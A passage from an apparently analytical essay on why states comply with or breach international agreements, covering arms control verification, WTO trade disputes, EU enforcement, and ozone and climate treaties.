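States kept the treaty's main limits much better than its tonnage limits for individual ships. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view that it would soon hear "from one source or another" about a new battleship. Spies could not measure a small excess in tonnage, but such an excess did not change the balance between fleets. The United States cancelled its entire programme of new battlecruisers and most of its new battleships, and the great powers spent less on large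 warships for over a decade, though they continued to compete in other weapons. The treaty required large cuts and had no inspectors or penalty clause, but the parties mostly kept its most important limits until one of them lawfully ended it.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, so it had to change little to comply.

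The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation set up in the 1970s, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Such work is hard to detect because vaccine laboratories use much of the same equipment, and satellite images cannot show what is growing inside a fermenter.

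In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised suspicions publicly in 1980 but could not prove them, and some leading American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force.

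No penalty followed. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before any foreigner had seen Russia's main military laboratories. The convention's members then spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would still miss a hidden programme and might expose drug companies' secrets and American defences against biological attack.

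Most members of the convention have never faced a serious accusation of making biological weapons. The convention may deserve little credit for this, because many armed forces regard germs as slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own troops. The lack of accusations is also weak evidence that members have no hidden programmes, since the Soviet Union could have been counted among the apparently compliant states until 1979.

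### A missile treaty that outlasted its inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country.

These inspections took years to negotiate. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept it either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The compromise that Coe and Vaynman describe limited continuous monitoring to one production site and used a sensor there that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Both governments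 knew that this system could miss some violations.

The right to inspect ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty entered into force. The United States later accused Russia of having begun flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008, and made the charge public in 2014. Russia replied that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles. In 2018 America's NATO allies endorsed the finding against Russia. The United States gave six months' notice under the treaty's exit clause and left in August 2019. Later that month it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

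The treaty therefore collapsed after inspections had ended. The inspectors had left several years before the tests that caused the dispute, and it is impossible to know whether they would have deterred Russia if they had stayed. Both governments also had another reason to leave the treaty, because China had never joined and was free to build these missiles.

Comparing the two treaties cannot isolate the effect of inspections, because biological weapons and missiles differ in too many other ways. Missiles are large, have no civilian use, and need flight tests that others can often track. Confirming that a country had no biological weapons would have been harder than watching it cut up missiles. Still, the INF inspections gave each side direct evidence that the other had destroyed its missiles, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention had to depend on accidents and defectors for evidence.

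### Iraq, North Korea and undeclared sites

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked material that states had declared. Iraq passed those checks while it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited.

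The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to admit inspectors with much wider powers than the IAEA normally had. Even then Iraq hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. The inspectors left in 1998, returned in 2002 and left again just before the American-led invasion of March 2003. American investigators later found no stockpiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

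The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to the discoveries of 1991. A state that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear industry. It must also let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. The protocol is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it, although refusing may arouse suspicion.

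North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites, and the IAEA demanded a special inspection of them. It had never before used that power to seek access to an undeclared site on suspicion of cheating. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

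In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on its plutonium production. Inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea maintained that only one day remained of the notice it had given in 1993. The other members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid. Even a valid withdrawal would not excuse any earlier breaches, because leaving a treaty does not cancel a state's responsibility for them.

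Inspectors quickly found evidence that North Korea was cheating, but this did not stop it from building a bomb. Attacking North Korea was extremely dangerous because Seoul lay within range of its artillery, and China was unwilling to support sanctions that might bring down the North Korean government. The case is a clear example of Iklé's problem. The freeze did slow North Korea's plutonium programme, so the rewards had some effect, although they did not last.

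The NPT's record is much better outside a few countries. North Korea is the only state to have joined the treaty without nuclear weapons, left and then tested one. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal, joined in 1991 and let inspectors reconstruct the history of its programme. Most of the other members never had a serious weapons programme, and many would probably not have wanted one even without the treaty. But some, such as Sweden, had studied building nuclear weapons before deciding against it.

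### Why a state may fear honest inspections

Inspectors who could see everything would detect cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that states don't agree to such inspections because inspectors learn about more than the banned weapons. A visit to a military base, for example, may also show how to attack it. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

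Their model shows how much detection the first requirement demands. One state may secretly try to arm, and the other watches it. In each period, λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds and τ is the chance that the other state detects it. The agreement creates a shared surplus, S, compared with conflict. A successful cheat ends up better off by G than if the other state had caught and punished it. Each attempt costs k, and δ is the discount factor. The agreement can hold if

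δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the state's expected loss from cheating. The state loses the surplus if the other state detects the attempt, or if the attempt succeeds and so becomes visible. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of trying.

If δ = 0.9, S = 1.7, G = 6 and k = 0.05, and a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other state must have at least a 24% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 59%. A state whose satellites and spies detect 30% of attempts could safely make an agreement in the first case but would need inspectors in the second. This adds to the detection-delay condition from the repeated prisoner's dilemma that states can choose how closely to watch each other, and that closer watching has drawbacks.

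Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections posed no risk to the inspected state's security, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The risk is highest when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to visit more places. It also rises when a state keeps other secrets at the same sites. For example, a ban on producing uranium or plutonium for bombs requires visits to a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases.

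The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein while inspectors were searching Iraq for weapons, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The agency that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but a tour of them would have shown potential assassins how he protected himself. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime, and Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at the palaces and the security agency's sites. American leaders took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

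The negotiations between the world wars fit the argument too. Governments could count battleships without inspectors, but they could not easily tell a civilian aircraft factory from a military one. France wanted inspections of land and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found how few supplies it had. A cabinet paper spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. The talks produced no limits on armies or air forces. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that when a technology has both military and civilian uses, governments do not want to restrict the civilian ones.

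Cold War attempts to freeze the number of missiles failed in 1964, but a similar effort, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then could count missile silos without inspectors on the ground.

A more recent case supports the fear of exposure, though less directly. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran let inspectors into its nuclear plants but kept them away from most military bases. Coe and Vaynman attributed this to the risk that easy access to those bases would help the United States choose targets. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed several of Iran's nuclear sites, including plants that inspectors had visited for years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers, which it denied. The attackers had their own intelligence,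 so the bombing does not prove that inspections supplied targets, but it gives other governments a reason to worry that they could.

### Objections to the argument

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, instead argues that agreements are scarce because China and Russia want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it, so they have no common goal to write into a treaty. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that rivals must be open to a deal before the details of monitoring matter. Coe and Vaynman reply that even hostile states would benefit from reaching the same balance of power at lower cost. That is true if both sides expect the same balance with or without an arms race, but a government that expects a race to leave it ahead has less reason to accept parity.

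Other scholars emphasise domestic politics. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that successful agreements have usually attracted several groups at once, including people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the rival. Fashions in policy also matter, and fear of inspectors does not explain one such change in the 1990s. According to CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former supporters of binding treaties decided in that decade that voluntary openness and joint projects to secure weapons would reduce nuclear dangers faster.

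Vaynman's own later work adds domestic upheaval as a factor. When a rival's politics become unstable, its enemies can no longer be sure that it will cheat, so an agreement with strict monitoring may be worth the risk. The INF Treaty followed this pattern, as American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

The trade-off is also hard to measure. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, note that it depends on what each side believes it needs to keep secret, and that these beliefs can change. In the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders decided that their generals objected to inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. If researchers' only evidence that inspection posed little danger is that the two sides reached agreement, the theory will fit every case. Coe and Vaynman reduce this problem by citing what officials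 wrote before the outcome, but much less evidence survives from the Soviet side.

They also overstate one conclusion when they write that the Iraq War "would have been avoided" without the trade-off. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and some American leaders wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found. The paper's evidence convincingly explains why Iraq resisted inspections, but it does not show that full access would have satisfied Washington.

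The proposed remedies also have limits. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state had complied and keep everything else secret, but both sides would have to believe that it could not be bribed or infiltrated. Better satellites would reduce the need for visits, but mainly for objects visible from above.

### After detection

Governments that discover a breach of a treaty often stay in it. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar station near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited one. The United States protested for years but did not withdraw. During that time it negotiated the INF agreement, but it made clear that the radar was an obstacle to a treaty on long-range weapons. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to tear the station down.

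The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, considers such patience a dangerous habit. It argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Egel and Vaynman are more favourable, pointing out that Soviet violations did not prevent valuable later agreements and that a flawed treaty can still supply information. The Open Skies Treaty allowed unarmed observation flights, some of which Russia restricted from about 2010. The United States still used the treaty to follow Russian activity around Ukraine in 2014, and lost that source of information when it withdrew in 2020.

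Some of Egel and Vaynman's examples are weaker than others. They say that Soviet violations did not cause the collapse of SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons. But the United States never ratified it, and in 1986 President Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer observe its limits. They also say that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other countries to use them. But most countries had no wish to use them, and their restraint did not protect the Syrians whom the government gassed after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

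The Krasnoyarsk case turned out well partly because the unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union little immediate advantage, so the United States could wait six years without much harm. Waiting did far more harm in North Korea, because the violation produced a weapon that later penalties could not easily remove.

Governments must also agree that a breach has happened. The US State Department publishes an annual report on whether countries are keeping their arms control agreements. Since 2021, including in the April 2025 edition, the department has stated that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. The reports are not a neutral verdict, because they come from a rival government that relies heavily on secret intelligence and regularly finds itself in compliance.

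American suspicions about Sverdlovsk were correct, but in 2002 American intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman note that it based this conclusion almost entirely on presumption, because analysts expected Iraq to hide the evidence well. The Security Council did not authorise the invasion that followed. Independent inspectors help to prevent both missed violations and false accusations.

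### Long compliance and open exits

Dramatic breaches attract more attention than routine compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and by July 2023 its own inspectors had confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. This greatly reduced the world's chemical arsenals, although Syria concealed part of its stock and inspectors could confirm the destruction only of what states had declared.

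New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Both met the limit by the 2018 deadline, and their inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia later refused to let the visits resume. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges but said it would respect the numerical limits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the suspension followed the loss of three earlier agreements, the INF Treaty, Open Skies and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

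The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing some of its own data in response. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably stayed close to the warhead limit in 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times. Without inspections, neither side could readily settle the question, because satellites can show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries. Russia seems to have complied selectively. It openly abandoned the obligations that let others check its arsenal while broadly keeping to the warhead limit.

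New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used, so its end was lawful. In September 2025, President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired he called for a new and better agreement. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. Each country could now lawfully add warheads, and neither had a right to inspect the other.

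The withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty on landmines that began in 2025 were also lawful, and the states that left had been complying. Finland, for example, joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. It announced in April 2025 that it planned to leave, and its membership ended in January 2026. Each departing government declared its intention in advance, so no detection was needed.

Open withdrawal is usually less dangerous to the other parties than secret cheating because it gives them time to prepare. Finland had also kept only a small number of mines, for training, so it could not immediately return to its former position. The value of a notice period depends on how quickly the departing state can gain an advantage. Two years' warning was enough for battleships, which took longer than that to build. North Korea, however, had already produced plutonium before it left the NPT and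 would have gained little from hiding its departure.

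## Case histories of trade, ozone and climate treaties

An illegal tariff is easier to deal with than a hidden weapons plant because exporters notice it at once, the government that imposed it can lift it within days, and the injured country can respond with its own tariffs. Penalties are therefore more likely to work in trade than in almost any other area. Environmental treaties are harder to enforce, because a country can't usefully respond to a neighbour's pollution by polluting more itself.

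### A trade dispute from complaint to retaliation

In 1989 the European Community, now the European Union (EU), banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. American farmers use these hormones widely, and in January 1996 the United States complained to the WTO.

A complaint starts with a request for consultations. If the two governments cannot settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually three trade experts, to judge the case. The panel on hormones ruled against the EU in August 1997. The EU appealed to the Appellate Body, a standing seven-member tribunal that reviews points of law. In January 1998 the Appellate Body agreed that the ban was illegal, because the EU had not based it on a proper assessment of the health risks.

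The WTO's members then adopted the ruling, which made it binding. Under GATT, the losing government could veto adoption. Today only a consensus of all members, including the winner, can block it. This almost never happens, as Reich (2017) notes in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system*.

If a state cannot comply immediately, it gets a "reasonable period of time" to do so, which an arbitrator set at 15 months for the EU. If the EU had changed its rules and the United States had still objected, a second panel could have reviewed the changes. But the EU kept the ban, so in 1999 the United States asked for permission to retaliate. WTO rules limit retaliation to the value of the trade lost because of the breach. Arbitrators put the American loss at $116.8 million a year, and the United States imposed 100% duties on European goods of that value, including Roquefort cheese and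 Dijon mustard.

The EU accepted the duties and kept the ban, which is still in force. In 2009 it agreed to admit more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States later dropped the duties.

Three and a half years passed between the complaint and the first retaliation. According to the Cato Institute (2019), disputes stayed close to the official time limits in the WTO's early years, but panels and governments later abandoned many of those limits. Delay benefits the losing government because nobody compensates the winner for trade lost in the meantime. Reich adds that a government's reputation for dragging out cases discourages others from complaining. Retaliation that only matches the harm may also be too weak to deter violations.

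### What the 90% figure counts

The WTO says its members comply with about 90% of rulings. This figure excludes breaches that nobody complains about. A government that keeps an illegal tariff for four years and lifts it after losing can also score as well as one that lifts it within a month. Defendants lose about 92% of disputes, according to Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*. That loss rate suggests that governments mostly bring cases they expect to win.

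Independent estimates of compliance are somewhat lower. Davey (2009), in *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement*, reports that losing governments carried out 83% of rulings in the system's first ten years, but only about 60% on time. Reich estimates roughly 80% by a different method. The WTO found at least one violation in 141 disputes between 1995 and 2015, and in 27 of them a winner later asked to retaliate. Reich counts the other 114 as compliance, assuming that a dissatisfied winner would have done so.

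In 2002 the EU won a case against an American law on trademarks confiscated by Cuba. Six years later the United States was still reporting every month that it had not complied, yet the EU had never sought permission to retaliate. Davey suggests that too little trade was at stake. The case is not on Reich's list of retaliation requests, so it counts as a success under his method.

Some of the compliance also changes little in practice. Many disputes concern special duties on imports that a government considers unfairly cheap or subsidised. Losing governments usually modified these duties instead of withdrawing them, and Davey found that about half of the modifications left the duty much the same. Governments generally complied on time with rulings against temporary emergency tariffs, but by then the tariffs had often been in place for most of their planned life.

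Reich examined 36 cases in which a second panel checked whether the losing government had complied with a ruling. In 33 of them, it had not fully complied. Winners challenge only the changes they find inadequate, so these cases do not show how often governments make inadequate changes. But honest confusion about the rulings is unlikely to explain so many failures.

Rich countries have the worst record of compliance. The United States was the target of 26 of the 38 requests to retaliate, and the EU was the target of six. Developing countries were defendants in 31% of the panel reports but the target of only one request, against Brazil. Davey found that developing countries complied on time in over 80% of cases, while the five rich members that had missed deadlines complied on time in 50%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if most breaches were caused by a lack of money and trained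 officials, as Chayes and Chayes suggest. Poorer countries may have complied more because they had more to fear from losing access to a large market.

Small countries also struggle to enforce the rulings they win. In 2005, Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling, and arbitrators valued its loss at $21 million a year. Duties on American goods would mainly have raised prices for Antiguans, so the WTO allowed Antigua to suspend protection for American copyrights and patents instead. Antigua has not used this right, and the United States has not complied with the ruling.

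The threat of retaliation can work better than retaliation itself. In 2002 the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel. The EU prepared a list of American goods to tax, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within weeks of the United States losing its WTO appeal in November 2003. Davey thinks the threat played a major role. He counts only four cases in which a government had retaliated by 2009, and is unsure that retaliation was decisive in any of them.

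A count of disputes cannot show how many illegal tariffs the system prevented. In the pooled statistical studies, trade treaties had their intended effects whether or not they included formal penalties.

### Appeals to a tribunal with no members

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment, complaining that the tribunal exceeded its powers and treated its past rulings as binding precedent. Kucik's figures give some support to the second complaint, since the Appellate Body followed its precedents 77% of the time. They do not suggest a bias against the United States, which lost 89% of its cases, slightly less often than the average defendant. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, and that member's term ended in November 2020.

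WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the empty tribunal, which restores the veto that losers had under GATT. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same a few weeks later with rulings against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

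Governments also brought fewer cases. Reich counted about 19 a year between 2007 and 2016, while members filed only five in 2020 and six in 2023. The pandemic may explain part of the drop in 2020, but not the low number in 2023.

In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and other members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead of the empty tribunal. Japan and the United Kingdom joined later, but the United States has not. The EU also passed a law in 2021 that lets it retaliate against a state that blocks a ruling by appealing to the empty tribunal.

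The stalemate continued in 2026. The United States blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). Governments have been negotiating over reform since 2022 (Trade β Blog, *TIMELINE*, 2026), but a WTO General Council meeting ended without a decision on it (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). On 24 November, WTO members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional US duties on its goods (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Even if a panel rules for Brazil, the United States can appeal and stop the ruling from taking effect.

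Most trade has nevertheless continued under the rules. In August 2025, after the United States had raised tariffs on nearly all its partners, the WTO estimated that about 72% of world goods trade still took place on its standard terms, down from about 80%. Most governments evidently had reasons to keep their tariffs within WTO limits even when nobody could force them to. But the limits did little to restrain the United States, the member with the largest market, once it wanted to exceed them.

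### Help first and fines later in the European Union

The EU's executive, the European Commission, investigates member states and prosecutes them before the EU's Court of Justice. The EU therefore does not rely on complaints from governments, which hesitate to accuse each other for fear of a complaint in return. The Commission opened more than 800 cases a year over the two decades that Tallberg (2002) studied in *Paths to Compliance*, while the WTO received about 30 a year in its first years.

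The Commission tries to prevent breaches before it accuses a government of one. It pays for environmental and regional projects, negotiates extra time for new members, arranges exchanges of officials and publishes guidance on unclear rules. If it still suspects a breach, it talks to the government informally, which clears up many misunderstandings. It sends a formal notice only after these talks, followed if necessary by a detailed legal opinion and a referral to the court. The table shows how many cases against the twelve older member states reached each stage between 1978 and 2000.

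| Stage | Cases | Share of formal notices |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice | 15,577 | 100% |
| Detailed legal opinion | 5,900 | 38% |
| Referral to the court | 1,737 | 11% |

The sharp drop does not prove that the threat of prosecution worked. Most proceedings were against governments that had failed to pass a required law correctly and on time, and many of them might eventually have passed it correctly without pressure.

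The introduction of fines gives better evidence. Until 1993, a government that ignored a judgment could face only another judgment, and the number of ignored judgments kept growing. After the court gained the power to impose fines, the Commission proposed them in 21 cases between 1997 and 2000, at rates from €6,000 to €264,000 a day. Only Greece had to pay, for dumping waste in Crete. The other governments backed down, including France in a case where it had ignored a judgment for eleven years.

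Tallberg found support for both schools' explanations of why states break the rules. Germany had no trouble with EU directives on air pollution because they followed German law, but Spain refused to carry them out because it would have had to spend heavily to upgrade its system. That fits the enforcement school's argument about depth. Finland's early breaches, by contrast, arose because the self-governing Åland Islands had to pass some of the laws separately, which held up the whole country. Once Finland found a way around this, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999, and fines could not have solved the problem as cheaply.

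Tallberg concludes that help and penalties work best together. Help removes unintended breaches, and the prospect of a fine makes governments take the earlier, friendlier stages seriously. Citizens and companies add to the pressure by suing for damages in national courts when their government's breach causes them losses.

Few other organisations could copy this system, because most governments do not want to give an independent prosecutor and court so much power. Even inside the EU, it does not always secure compliance. In June 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for every further day it ignored a judgment on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds, but the government did not change its asylum rules that year.

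### Did states that missed their pollution targets have an excuse?

The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol is a good test of Chayes and Chayes' explanations for breaches because it set exact national limits on four air pollutants for 2010 and had no strong penalties. All parties met their sulphur limits, but several exceeded their limits for other pollutants.

The parties never disagreed about what their emission limits meant, so ambiguity does not explain the failures. Germany, for example, could emit no more than 1,081,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year from 2010, and it exceeded this limit by 23%. The parties also had eleven years to prepare. Unexpected developments, especially in road transport, account for only a small part of the excess.

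A lack of means explains even less. Across 176 national targets in this protocol and four earlier ones on European air pollution, richer and better-governed states did worse after adjusting for how demanding each target was. An increase in government effectiveness about the size of the gap between Portugal and Finland was associated with a result about 11 percentage points worse relative to the target.

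Norway shows how this could happen. Its officials estimated in 1999 that meeting the limit for nitrogen oxides would cost 200 to 300 million kroner a year, a modest sum for a rich oil producer. Experts warned repeatedly that Norway would exceed the limit, and officials proposed a tax on the emissions. Successive governments rejected the tax while they used the same capable civil service to expand oil and gas production. Harald Rensvik, the top civil servant in the environment ministry from 1996 to 2011, said that the ministries backing the oil industry had usually prevailed.

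Norway introduced the tax in 2007, too late to meet the deadline. No other state had threatened Norway, so the enforcement school cannot easily explain the decision. An election had given an environmentalist party influence over the policy, and the approaching deadline may have made officials take the promise more seriously.

These results come from European states, few of which were very poor, so money and expertise may still matter elsewhere. They also do not directly measure how much each government wanted to comply, which may matter most.

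Another comparison supports Tallberg's conclusion. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required European states to freeze their nitrogen oxide emissions, but had little or no effect. EU directives considerably reduced emissions in member states over the following years. The directives imposed different rules from the protocol, so the EU's stronger enforcement may not be the only reason they worked better.

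### Ozone: trade limits, money and measurements of the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010.

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later to stop buying products containing CFCs from them. Countries that stayed out therefore lost both customers and suppliers. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create a fund that pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Every country in the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

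The Montreal Protocol's procedure for dealing with breaches is weak. According to *Enforcing International Law* (Victor, 2000), governments designed it after they had accepted most of their obligations, and those that feared strong enforcement agreed only to a soft version. The procedure handled minor breaches well enough, but Russia kept making CFCs after the 1996 deadline and changed course only in response to large payments and threats of trade sanctions, neither of which came from the procedure.

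Members report their own production, so a government could miss or conceal illegal factories. Scientists can check the total because CFCs stay in the air for decades. CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam, lasts about fifty years. Countries had reported that production had almost ended, so its concentration should have fallen steadily. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka and colleagues showed that the decline slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, so the source had to be in the north.

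Measuring stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma helped to locate the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. When the wind came from eastern China, they recorded higher peaks of the gas than before 2013. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used weather models to work out where the polluted air had been. They estimated that emissions from eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, which was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They could not trace the rest because many industrial regions have no station nearby.

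The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies told it they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's government sent inspectors and shut down illegal production, and in 2020 a court jailed the head of a foam company. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000, close to their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, below their average for 2008 to 2012.

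No country penalized China. Foreign scientists exposed the breach, and the Chinese state used its own law against the companies responsible. This is one of the best cases for the managerial school's view that transparency promotes compliance, though the temptation was small, since a few foam makers saved money but the state gained little. Detection also took more than five years. Emissions began rising around 2012, and the first paper appeared in May 2018. The delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, which takes decades to heal.

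It is less clear how much of the original decline in CFCs the treaty caused. Barrett argued that the first cuts would largely have happened anyway, because the countries that made them gained from acting alone. He cites American government estimates that the United States would have gained over $1.3 trillion by acting alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997), James Murdoch and Todd Sandler examined 61 countries and found that many had cut their emissions between 1986 and 1989 by more than the treaty then required. Richer and politically freer countries cut more, as one would expect if each was acting in its own interest.

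The treaty may still have caused some of those early cuts, since companies that expect a ban have reason to prepare for it. The argument also covers only the first few years, and does not explain why China and India joined after they were offered money or why Russia closed its factories. The treaty probably mattered more for the countries that joined later than for the rich countries that started it.

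### Kyoto and Paris: a penalty that states could avoid, and none at all

Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess plus another 30% in the next period, and could not sell emission permits until it had a plan for making up the excess. But a country could avoid the penalty by leaving the protocol. It could also ask for a limit high enough to offset the penalty, since each country negotiated its own limit for the next period.

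Canada had promised to cut its emissions by 6%, but by 2010 they were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 it gave a year's notice under the exit clause. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, said staying would have cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly to buy permits from other countries. Canada's membership ended two weeks before the first period did, so it never faced the penalty. The United States had signed the protocol but never ratified it.

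Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part to the end complied. Nine of them emitted more than their limits and covered the difference with permits. Together the 36 emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed, but about 2.2 billion of that came from the earlier economic collapse of the formerly communist countries.

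Some evidence still suggests that the treaty changed behaviour. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012) estimated that Kyoto's limits reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7%. But the emissions from producing what these countries consumed did not fall, because they imported more goods whose production caused emissions elsewhere. If the estimate is right, this shift of emissions abroad, known as leakage, cancelled the benefit of the domestic cuts.

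The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned negotiated limits. Each country must set its own target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years, but it has no legal duty to reach the target. The committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Nearly every country joined. The United States lawfully left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

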